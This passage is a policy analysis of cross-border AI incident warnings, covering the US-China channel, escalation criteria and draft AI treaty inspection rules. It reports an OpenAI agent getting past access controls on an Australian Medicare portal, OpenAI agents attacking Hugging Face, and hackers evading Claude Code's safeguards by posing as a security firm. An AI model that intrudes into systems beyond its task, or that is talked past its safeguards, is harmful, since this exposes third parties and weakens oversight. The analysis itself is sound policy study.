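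The 1971 agreement with Moscow went beyond a right to send warnings and required them for certain nuclear incidents. Neither text of September 2026 requires any warning, so a government that hid a serious AI incident would not break any published promise.

Reports also differ on whose incidents the channel covers. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) says Bessent suggested that either side could send warnings about incidents "involving its models", which would make the channel a way for states to disclose their own incidents. The other reports of the speech contain no such limit. The difference matters greatly to an affected state. If an AI agent is disrupting a country's hospitals, its government mainly wants to ask questions, and it may not know whose model is responsible. The other side would probably accept such a message, but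 nothing made public obliges it to reply.

Neither text mentions talks about a particular incident, so a government that wanted them would need the other's agreement at the time. The AI dialogue is no substitute, because it covers risks and benefits in general and the two governments have announced only one further session. By comparison, the 1998 maritime agreement provides for annual meetings, though China suspended them in 2022.

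There is no public deadline either, apart from Bessent's "promptly".

EconoTimes noted in mid-November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The threshold for sending one is not public either. The two governments may have settled some of this privately, and they have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as the duty officers' names and telephone numbers. But for the channel to work, they would soon have to disclose the threshold, because AI companies would need to know which incidents to report to their own governments.

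This arrangement largely avoids the sovereignty objection because neither government can use it to summon the other. But it provides no verification, so if China receives no warnings, it cannot tell whether American laboratories have had no serious incidents or the US government has decided not to mention them.

### What should count as an incident

Triolo told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. The order makes sense because a company's engineers will often be the first to notice that a model has done something dangerous, and their government has to learn of it before it can tell the other.

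Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, made similar suggestions at a forum in Hong Kong. He said incident reporting should be mandatory and that the US and China should align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which incidents to report, according to The Free Press Journal. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, though Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

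The experts differ more on which incidents would trigger consultation. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution think tank in Washington, expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage. He gave VOA the example of a hospital forced to close because an AI system had accidentally launched a cyberattack.

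Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese provincial government's network during a test and copies some files, but damages nothing. This would warrant a warning under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's. An early warning would let the Chinese authorities look for other intrusions. If such break-ins became common, though, there might be so many alerts that nobody read them carefully. Chan's threshold would reserve the channel for emergencies, but some warnings would then arrive only after serious harm, such as a hospital closing.

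The two governments could use the lower threshold for messages between technical staff and the higher one for contact between ministers. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both countries' leaders should quickly learn of any incident that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

Sisson also distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction would help with the follow-up, since a government would explain an accident but investigate an attack, but it would be a poor condition for sending a warning, because in the first hours nobody may know which has happened. That uncertainty is also a reason to warn early. A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that rivals could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

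One Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina considers a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and recommends narrower steps, including scenario exercises and a dialogue on terminology. Exercises would be an easy way to compare the two countries' thresholds for sending a warning, because officials in each could receive the same hypothetical incident and decide separately whether to send one. If they often disagreed, negotiators would know which terms to clarify.

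Abiri raises the more basic objection that incident reporting only helps after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's planned exchange on testing would be a start, but no public text commits either side to a particular test.

### Who would answer

Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the countries' existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials to the 2024 Geneva meeting, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Without technical staff on the channel, a diplomat who received a warning about an AI agent might need to find an engineer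 to explain it.

The mismatch reflected different ideas of what the talks were for. Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing technological risk, whereas Beijing seemed to see them partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. If Beijing still sees them that way, it may be more willing to suspend them when relations sour, which is when a warning would be most useful.

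One advantage of putting Bessent and He in charge is that they have direct access to their leaders and meet fairly often. The September talks were the eighth round of trade consultations. But neither the US Treasury nor a vice-premier responsible for trade would normally handle a computer emergency at night. The two men could supervise the channel while people with other skills ran it.

Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Even if officials had little to report, regular contact would show them whether the line worked and who answered it, and give them some idea of how the other side usually described a problem.

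### Why both governments are cautious

In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, as writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A duty to answer a message by a deadline is far from global governance, but an administration with this concern will probably be wary of binding promises. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

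The rivalry makes cooperation harder in other ways. On the day he announced the agreement on military AI, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, believes September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is behind in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up.

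China complains that Washington asks for cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports, as China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) did on 12 November. Four days later the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, with rules that also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Before the change, one American think tank had forecast that such rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

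China's Commerce Ministry said the curbs violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. There is only weak evidence that the chip dispute caused the silence about 27 November, even though the AI dialogue belongs to that ministry's consultation mechanism. In the same week, China extended a pause on its own restrictions on critical mineral exports and went ahead with the farm talks, so it was not boycotting the United States in general.

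Both governments also have to consider how the other would use a warning. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, list accusations of AI theft among the obstacles. A useful warning describes what a model did and how it got into a system, which may reveal the abilities of an unreleased model or a weakness that engineers have not yet fixed. If a Chinese model had attacked American companies, a warning from Beijing would give Washington an argument for further chip controls. These are inferences about motives, since neither government has publicly discussed the risks of sending a warning. But Triolo expects that whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

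The two governments could reduce the risk by limiting the first message to what the other side needs to protect itself, such as the affected systems and a way to shut the agent out, and explaining the cause later. They could also agree to keep warnings confidential, as they did with talks under the maritime agreement, and state that sending one is not an admission of responsibility. These promises would make a public accusation less likely, but officials could still consider the warning when they next decided on export controls.

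## AI agents and AI misuse across borders: how each trigger would have worked

The triggers can be checked against the dates of two recent incidents. In June 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into a health statistics website run by the Australian government. In September 2025 Anthropic, another American company, caught hackers using its model Claude to spy on organisations in several countries, and it later blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The Australian case was an accident between allies, while the espionage looks like a deliberate attack by a rival.

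### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, had a website where researchers could look up aggregated spending figures. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then got past the access controls on the Medicare site, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

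| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent retrieves public and non-public files from the Medicare site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency |
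| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the break-in |
| 22 September | Officials and OpenAI hold a technical meeting |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in New York for the UN General Assembly, makes it public |

Nobody knew about the break-in for nearly eight weeks, and only OpenAI knew for about four weeks after that. The company found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs, a review it began after its agents attacked another company in July. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account once it had finished investigating, and concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

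The Australian government then lost another nine days itself. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI* reported that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about both the delay and how the company had given notice. The nuclear accident convention requires a round-the-clock contact point, which might have saved most of those nine days.

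Even after reading the email, the government did not understand everything the agent had done. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said the full extent of the agent's actions became clear only at the technical meeting on 22 September.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the files contained aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that he also said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared entirely normal. The documents released two months later describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of those sites, which belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Ministers who consult a foreign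 government in the first days after an incident will often rely on an account that later changes.

### Whether Canberra consulted Washington

There is no public sign that the two governments held talks about the break-in. Albanese took his complaint to Altman. Neither government appears to have published the date Washington learned of the break-in.

Australia could have requested talks with the United States, which was the state of origin because OpenAI has its headquarters there. Article III of the ANZUS treaty would have allowed this if Australia considered its security threatened in the Pacific. But the damage was slight, and OpenAI had the records and was offering to explain them, so most governments would probably have called the company first too.

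Washington could still have helped by questioning OpenAI independently and asking whether the same agents had entered systems in other countries. Without that help, Australia had to rely heavily on OpenAI's account of its own agent. The Australian Signals Directorate could examine the Medicare server, but OpenAI held the records of what it had asked the agent to do and what else the agent had done.

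Direct contact with a company also helps a government only if it knows what to ask. Marles had met Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the break-in, according to a *Guardian* report that Bot Mutiny relayed.

### Hugging Face and the time it takes to find the attacker

The attack that prompted OpenAI's review hit Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found only on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

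For at least four days, a victim knew about the attack but the public did not know who was behind it. Both companies are American, and no government had to summon another. If the victim had been a ministry in a third country, its government would have had the right to call talks but would not have known with whom. OpenAI could identify who was responsible within days because it could search its own records. An outside investigator without them might have needed months.

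### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic published its report on the espionage campaign on 13 November 2025. The company said it had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, banning accounts, warning affected organisations where appropriate and working with the authorities. The hackers had tried to get into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. They used Claude Code, which can carry out programming tasks by itself, and got round its safeguards partly by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm.

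Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Its evidence was fairly good, because it could see what the accounts had asked Claude to do and what Claude did next. It also admitted that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, which suggests it was not trying to exaggerate its product's abilities.

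Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state was responsible, but did not publish the evidence linking the accounts to Beijing. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the report and that China opposes hacking. Some security researchers in other countries complained that the report left out the technical traces defenders normally share, such as the addresses attackers used, so nobody else could check the attribution. Others doubted that the AI had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed, and suspected the company of advertising its model or making a case for regulation.

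Anthropic had legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence, since publishing it could have helped the hackers avoid detection next time. Its account of how the hackers used Claude deserves more trust than its account of who they were. A government that relied on the report to confront China would have had little evidence to present if Beijing denied everything.

### Analysis: four triggers applied to both cases

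The dates below are hypothetical, because no agreement in force at the time gave the affected states these rights over AI incidents. They are based on three assumptions: that Australia, the United States, China and the countries targeted in 2025 had all accepted the rule in question; that an affected state could act on its own opinion, without proof; and that the international body could use unofficial reports, as WHO can under the health regulations.

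| Trigger | Medicare: earliest date | Medicare: who could have stopped it | Espionage: earliest date | Espionage: who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request by the affected state | 11 September 2026 | Nobody abroad | Late September 2025, if a target had told its government | Nobody, though China could have attended and denied everything |
| Mutual agreement | 11 September, if Washington had agreed at once | Either government | Late September, if China had agreed | China |
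| Notification by the state of origin | 12 August, if OpenAI had told Washington at once | OpenAI or the US government, by staying silent | Mid-September from Washington; probably never from Beijing | Anthropic or either government, by staying silent |
| Decision by an international body | 12 August, if OpenAI had told the body | OpenAI by staying silent, or the body's head by declining to act | Mid-September, if Anthropic had told the body | Anthropic by staying silent, or the body's head by declining to act |

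Several of these dates are optimistic. On 11 September Services Australia had an email it had not yet checked. If the rule had required a confirmed break-in, Australia could not have called talks until 15 September. The senior officials who would normally request talks did not learn of the matter until about 19 September, and Albanese had spoken to Altman by the 24th. A unilateral trigger would therefore have gained Australia a few days at most. A trigger requiring both states to agree would probably have been almost as fast, because Washington had no obvious reason to refuse to talk to an ally about spending statistics.

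Notification by the state of origin would have worked much better in the Medicare case, possibly gaining four weeks. But the US government could not have reported the break-in before it knew about it, and its first chance to find out came when OpenAI recorded it.

In the espionage case, "state of origin" could mean either China or the United States. If Anthropic was right, the hackers presumably worked in or for China, but they used an American company's model. China was very unlikely to report its own spies. The United States could have warned the affected states within days of Anthropic's discovery, and it may have warned some of them privately, since Anthropic says it worked with the authorities.

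An affected state would therefore have done better to call the United States than China. The American government could have helped it find out which accounts had attacked its companies and what they had taken. Drafters could let an affected state summon the country where the developer is based to consultations without accusing anyone of the attack. That country would accept such a request much more readily, because it could help without admitting wrongdoing.

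An international body depends on others to tell it about incidents. If OpenAI and Australia had both kept quiet, it would have learned of the Medicare break-in on 24 September, when everyone else did. But it could have used news of one incident to ask about others. After Hugging Face disclosed the July attack and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, an official could have asked Washington whether those agents had broken into anything abroad. In late July, the truthful answer would have been that OpenAI did not know yet. But with a formal question still open, OpenAI would have found it awkward to withhold its August findings for a month.

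### While only the company knows

No trigger could have helped Australia before OpenAI discovered the break-in, and for the next four weeks every trigger depended on whether the company chose to disclose it. Who may call talks matters little during that time, because a state cannot use even an unrestricted right to consult if it has not heard that anything is wrong.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that in most of the incident types it examined, AI developers see nearly all the early warning signs but have the least incentive to report them. Developers also often cannot tell how much harm has followed, while the people who could assess the harm do not know what caused it. The paper concludes that reporting should be mandatory.

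A reporting duty would have helped Australia only if it covered incidents with little confirmed harm. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as deaths, serious damage to health or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. Gomez and colleagues criticise both laws for waiting until harm is confirmed. A break-in that exposed some spending statistics and internal file names would fit neither definition well. Both laws also send reports to officials in Europe or California, who would still need a reason and a channel to tell the Australian government.

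OpenAI's explanation for its silence would apply to many future incidents. A company that reports early may have to correct itself later, and a hasty warning about a harmless event wastes the time of the officials who receive it. Requiring companies to send a short warning within a day or two of discovery, and a detailed account when it is ready, would solve most of these problems. OpenAI had enough information for a first report by 12 August.

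The company could report directly to the affected state, as OpenAI eventually did, which is faster than waiting for the company's own government to pass the report on. But a company can also decide when the public hears about an incident, and the documents tabled in Canberra show staffers worrying that OpenAI would announce the break-in before the government was ready. If the company told both governments at the same time, it would have less control over the timing, and the affected state would have a contact in Washington.

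Even a strict duty could not have covered the eight weeks before OpenAI reviewed its old records, which it did only after the Hugging Face attack had shown that its agents might do such things. To shorten that delay, companies would have to monitor their agents while the agents are working, or website owners would have to notice intrusions themselves. The Australian government is investigating why its own security agencies missed this one.

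### When the other party is the suspect

A trigger that required both governments' agreement would have worked fairly well over the Medicare site but badly over the espionage, because in the espionage case the government whose consent was needed had something to hide. The break-ins themselves explain little of the difference, since in both cases an AI system entered computers abroad without permission.

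China would have had little reason to agree to talks about the campaign. If Anthropic's accusation was true, talks would have invited questions about an intelligence operation. If it was false, China might have wanted to clear its name, but it would have had trouble rebutting evidence it had not seen, and attending could have made the accusation look more credible. Under a consent rule, China could have politely refused in either case and lost nothing. The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 would not have changed this, since its published terms do not require an answer.

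A right to summon China would have brought only modest gains. Beijing would probably have repeated its denial, as Russia did over its troops near Ukraine. But the affected governments could have asked for specific help, such as shutting down servers in China that the hackers might have used, and they would have learned something from a refusal. A spy agency caught in the act might also have stopped for a while. A government would have to weigh these gains against revealing what its intelligence services knew.

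Asking for talks with Washington instead works only if the developer and the attackers are in different countries. If a Chinese state group had used a Chinese company's model, Beijing would have controlled both the evidence and the consent to talks. Beijing would face the same problem if an American agency used an American model against China.

### Criteria for deciding when an incident is serious enough

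A trigger also needs a ground, and the US–China channel has no published definition of an AI incident. Gomez and colleagues wrote their criteria to fill gaps of this sort. They come from a working group on AI governance run by Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, together with the think tank The Future Society. They started with 27 possible tests and kept eight, which an official would apply in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor of this?
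2. Is the AI system within the scope of the rules, or does an exemption apply, for example for military systems?
3. Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation? The conditions include expert-level help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model, and an AI system that has evaded its developer's control.
4. Should the official assess the incident by itself or as part of a pattern?
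5. How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale?
6. Do countries need to work together to stop it spreading?
7. Could any irreversible harm affect other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a risk relevant to other developers or countries?

The result is escalation, an alert or no action. Escalation brings an international response, while an alert provides information or technical support. In terms of the obligations compared earlier, an alert is close to notification, and escalation would normally involve consultation.

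The condition for immediate escalation is sensible because it can be met before any harm occurs. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that there may be little time to intervene in such cases, and that no single organisation can see the whole chain of events. For example, a developer may know that thieves have copied its model but be unable to find out what they do with it.

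#### Irreversible harm

Gomez and colleagues use a number, *D*, to measure how much of the damage from an incident is permanent. It ranges from 0 if everything can return to its earlier state to 1 if nothing can. An official estimates *D* separately for four stages of recovery: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the AI system, repairing the technology, and restoring things like public trust or a working market. If nobody can regain control, *D* counts as 1 for the later stages too.

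The overall damage is then (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*r, where *C* is the cost for each person or organisation affected, *N* is the number affected, and *C*r is the cost of reaching a new normal. Officials will seldom know these values at the start, so they base their first decision only on the highest value of *D* that fits the first report, and lower that value as they learn more. This follows the reasoning in environmental economics that when harm may be permanent and the facts are uncertain, it is worth giving something up to keep options open.

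Services Australia did roughly the opposite with OpenAI's email. In it, OpenAI said that an AI model had made a government server carry out its instructions, and that the company had found no evidence of lasting access or stolen personal data. Until somebody checked, the worst plausible case was that an outsider could still get in. Under a worst-case rule, the agency would have raised the alarm on 11 September and lowered it after the checks. Instead, its staff began by validating the report the following Monday, and the prime minister's office heard about it several days after they had confirmed it. The delay turned out to do no damage, but staff could not have known that on 11 September.

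#### Both cases under the criteria

Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten real incidents. They recommended escalation for the espionage campaign and four others, an alert for two, and no action for three. They described the campaign as an attack on critical national infrastructure in several countries, which is somewhat stronger than Anthropic's own list of targets and may have raised the severity rating. But escalation seems right even on the milder description, because the hackers worked across borders and the data they copied could not be made secret again.

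A national security exemption could have changed that result, because a state that employed the hackers could call the campaign an intelligence matter and declare it out of scope. The longer version of the framework would prevent this because it proposes no exempt domains, though the test still excludes the Israeli military's use of AI to choose targets. Drafters would need to say which version they mean. Large military powers are unlikely to accept a treaty that covers their weapons, so a narrow exemption that does not cover attacks on civilian organisations may be the best available.

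The Medicare break-in happened after Gomez and colleagues had finished their paper, so its rating is a matter of judgement. AI clearly caused it, no exemption applied, and the harm was low and had stopped. It therefore looks like a near miss that warranted an alert, much like a case in their sample in which an AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

Two of the tests could push it higher. A strict official might say the agent evaded its developer's control, because it did something OpenAI had not intended and nobody noticed for weeks. A more moderate official would object that the agent got past Australia's barriers rather than OpenAI's, and that the company could presumably have switched it off. The test for patterns gives a better reason to escalate. Gomez and colleagues recommend treating minor incidents as a group if they happen close together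 and share a cause, such as the same model or similar behaviour. By mid-August OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into both Hugging Face and a government website within a month. Here too, only OpenAI could see the pattern at the time.

The criteria are a reasonable starting point for negotiators, but they were tested on only ten incidents, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge some of these differently. They also leave open which institution should apply the criteria. The state of origin can rate its own incident as minor and say nothing, while an affected state would be tempted to overstate how serious it is. The two governments could let either of them trigger consultation alone if it finds that the criteria are met and briefly explains why.

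### Triggers agreed before a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect little binding cooperation until a crisis makes inaction too damaging, so they want governments to draft agreements now and keep them ready. They cite as a precedent the 2016 Kigali Amendment on gases used in refrigeration, which governments agreed on fairly quickly once the politics allowed because a draft had existed for years.

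These ready-made agreements would include "red lines", kinds of AI risk that states have declared unacceptable in advance. Crossing one would activate a protocol. For example, if somebody used AI to design a biological weapon, the protocol might require the threat to be reported. International organisations could also prepare protocols. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies write one for cross-border AI incidents, which the office could use without waiting for every state to agree.

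If governments agree in advance on what justifies emergency consultation, they don't have to argue about that during the emergency. They can still argue over whether it has happened, as Washington and Moscow could under their 1973 agreement. The trigger should therefore describe an event that somebody can check quickly. "An AI system has entered a foreign government's computers without permission" would have covered the Medicare break-in, on facts OpenAI had by 12 August, and the hackers' entry into any government agency in 2025, whoever they worked for. "A hostile AI attack" would have left both cases in dispute, because nobody had ordered the agent to break in and China did not admit to sponsoring the hackers.

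Wilkinson and colleagues separately propose that each country's domestic law include emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. These powers would let a government quickly demand data, temporarily restrict a system and open international channels, within limits set by courts and public scrutiny. They could supply the information that consultation needs, though they would not entitle one state to summon another. If Washington had been able to demand OpenAI's agent records after the Hugging Face attack, it might have learned about the Australian website no later than OpenAI did. However, a government could use a vague definition of an emergency to search a company it dislikes. Court supervision only partly answers this objection, because judges usually defer to governments in a crisis.

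The essay *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* proposes that governments act even when they only suspect that AI is involved. This would have been useful in the days after the Hugging Face attack, when the victim had disclosed the damage but nobody had publicly traced it to OpenAI's agents. But the proposal conflicts with one result of Gomez and colleagues' test. They recommended no action over an alleged ricin poisoning plot in India, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part and the accused already knew some toxicology.

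Ordinary criminals cause most computer break-ins, and if every unexplained one led to a meeting between governments, officials would soon stop taking the meetings seriously. But investigators may need weeks to confirm what an AI system did, and a biological attack would continue in the meantime. A government could match its request to its confidence. A suspicion would entitle it to ask a question and get a quick answer, while talks would require better evidence unless many lives were at risk. This would not have made Australia's warning any earlier, because the officials responsible for the Medicare site suspected nothing before 11 September.

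## Suspected covert training: inspection requests in proposed AI treaties

Covert training may leave no victim to report it, so a foreign government would have to notice indirect signs, such as missing chips or a factory that uses too much electricity. It would then have to work out what it is entitled to ask. Because no treaty limits AI training yet, the rules for such a case exist only in proposals.

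The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, has published a detailed proposal for an AI treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They concede that the political will for this does not exist today.

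### What the draft would forbid

The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission.

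Chips are easier to count than operations, so the draft also controls the hardware. Each country must put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) in a facility it has declared and opened to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

A government could cheat by hiding chips at an undeclared site or by lying about how it uses its declared chips. Challenge inspections would mostly deal with undeclared sites, since declared sites would already be under continuous monitoring.

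### From a question to an inspection

A party that suspects another of covert training notifies the suspected state, the agreement's Executive Council and the head of its technical body. The suspected state must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification. Scher and colleagues halved that because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

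One party alone can trigger this first step because nobody can block it. The accused state must then answer a question but does not have to hold talks, though the council can ask the technical body to convene closed technical sessions.

If the answer does not resolve its suspicion, the suspicious state can request a challenge inspection. It can probably also request one without first asking for clarification, because the article on inspections requires only "credible information" and does not mention an earlier request. A government might prefer this if it feared alerting the suspect. The council can also propose an inspection, using the technical body's analysis of intelligence from several countries.

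Once the council calls for an inspection, the host has 24 hours to give access. In the meantime, other parties may watch the site and search any people or vehicles that leave it. This is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which exempts people on foot and in private cars. Both the host and the requesting state must approve the inspectors, so a host could stall by rejecting names. To limit this, the technical body is supposed to keep lists of acceptable inspectors ready. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

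The 24 hours start only when the council has decided, and the draft sets no deadline for the decision.

### The accused state's veto

The council's only initial members are the United States and China, and it approves inspections by consensus. No clause stops a member from voting on an inspection of its own territory, so if the United States suspected a secret project in China, China could block the inspection. Inspections between the two countries most likely to suspect each other therefore require both to agree.

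Parties other than the United States and China can request inspections but have no vote on them. A Japanese request to inspect a Chinese site would need China's consent, while a Chinese request to inspect a Japanese site would need only US consent.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled the inspection mechanism in the MIRI draft on the Chemical Weapons Convention. But under the convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless a vote blocks it, and neither the accusing state nor the accused state takes part in the decision. The MIRI draft requires a vote in favour and lets the accused state take part.

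The proposal gives three reasons for the council's design: no agreement would work without the United States and China, because they lead in AI; a small council can change the rules quickly; and the design aims to give each government enough assurance while limiting its autonomy as little as possible. The commentary calls challenge inspections critical, because governments that see no credible threat of detection may fear that their rivals will cheat. It does not explain how the threat stays credible if the suspected government can refuse an inspection.

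The draft has other ways to detect cheating. American and Chinese inspectors would approve medium-sized training runs in person, and each government would keep using its own spies and satellites. Refusing an inspection would also be some evidence of cheating, but a state would refuse too if it were protecting a military secret that didn't violate the treaty.

### How the book's treaty differs

A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Much of the wording is identical, but the council is very different.

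| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Who may request an inspection | Any party | Any party |
| Council | The United States and China at first | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Vote needed | Consensus | Majority |
| Can an accused council member block it alone? | Yes | No |
| Clarification | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, answer in five days | The same |
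| Access | Within 24 hours of the council's call | The same |
| Inspectors | Individuals whom both states approve | Officials of a new international agency whom both states approve |
| Yearly limit for each country | 20, unless the council changes it by consensus | 20, unless the council changes it by majority |

Under the book's draft, eight votes are enough to send inspectors into China or the United States, and neither country has a veto. This makes the threat of inspection much more credible, but either country also seems much less likely to sign. The MIRI researchers seem to have accepted a weaker inspection power to produce a text that both countries might at least consider.

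The drafts also differ on confidentiality. The agency in the book's treaty keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation. In the MIRI draft, the technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Inspectors are supposed to report only what is relevant, but a company would have good reason to worry about what a rival government might receive.

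The idea of limiting computing power by treaty predates the 2025 drafts. In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a proposed treaty whose main provision was a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train an AI system. It left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations, whereas the 2025 drafts specify who votes on an inspection and how soon inspectors must be let in.

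### Force without the council's approval

Both drafts let a party take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. These actions can include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Under the drafts, any unauthorised training above the limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence, so evidence of a large secret training run might be enough to permit them.

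The clause allows force only as a last resort, and except in an emergency a state must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The state must publicly name its target and the conditions under which it would stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the council reviews each action afterwards.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States could bomb a suspicious building in China without a prior vote or anyone's consent, although inspectors would need China's consent to look inside it. The United States could presumably also use its council vote to block a finding that the attack was unjustified.

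Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves anyway, and that writing this down strengthens deterrence and limits abuse. The point about deterrence is reasonable, but it is less plausible that a nuclear power would keep a promise not to treat an air strike on its territory as a provocation. The order of consent should be reversed, so that inspections are easier to obtain than permission to use force. The book's draft is better in this respect because a majority can send inspectors to settle a suspicion before anyone considers an attack.

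### What could support a suspicion

The value of each kind of evidence depends on how many chips a state is hiding. Scher and colleagues rated several methods for finding clusters abroad, based on their own estimates rather than tests, and calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the banned level of training.

| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellite images | Power use | Chip sales records | Whistleblowers |
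|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not rated as useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 4 months | Not rated as useful | Not rated as useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Not rated as useful | Not rated as useful | Very useful | Very useful |

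Large hidden clusters are the easiest to detect, but they could exceed the training limit before an inspector arrived. A state with 10,000 hidden chips would need little more than a day to do so, and it has five days to answer a question, so inspectors would often be looking for traces of a finished run. A cluster of 100 chips would take months, which leaves plenty of time to catch those responsible, but it would be almost invisible in satellite images.

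However, a state would need longer to train a very powerful model. A run at a hundred times the limit would occupy 10,000 chips for about four months.

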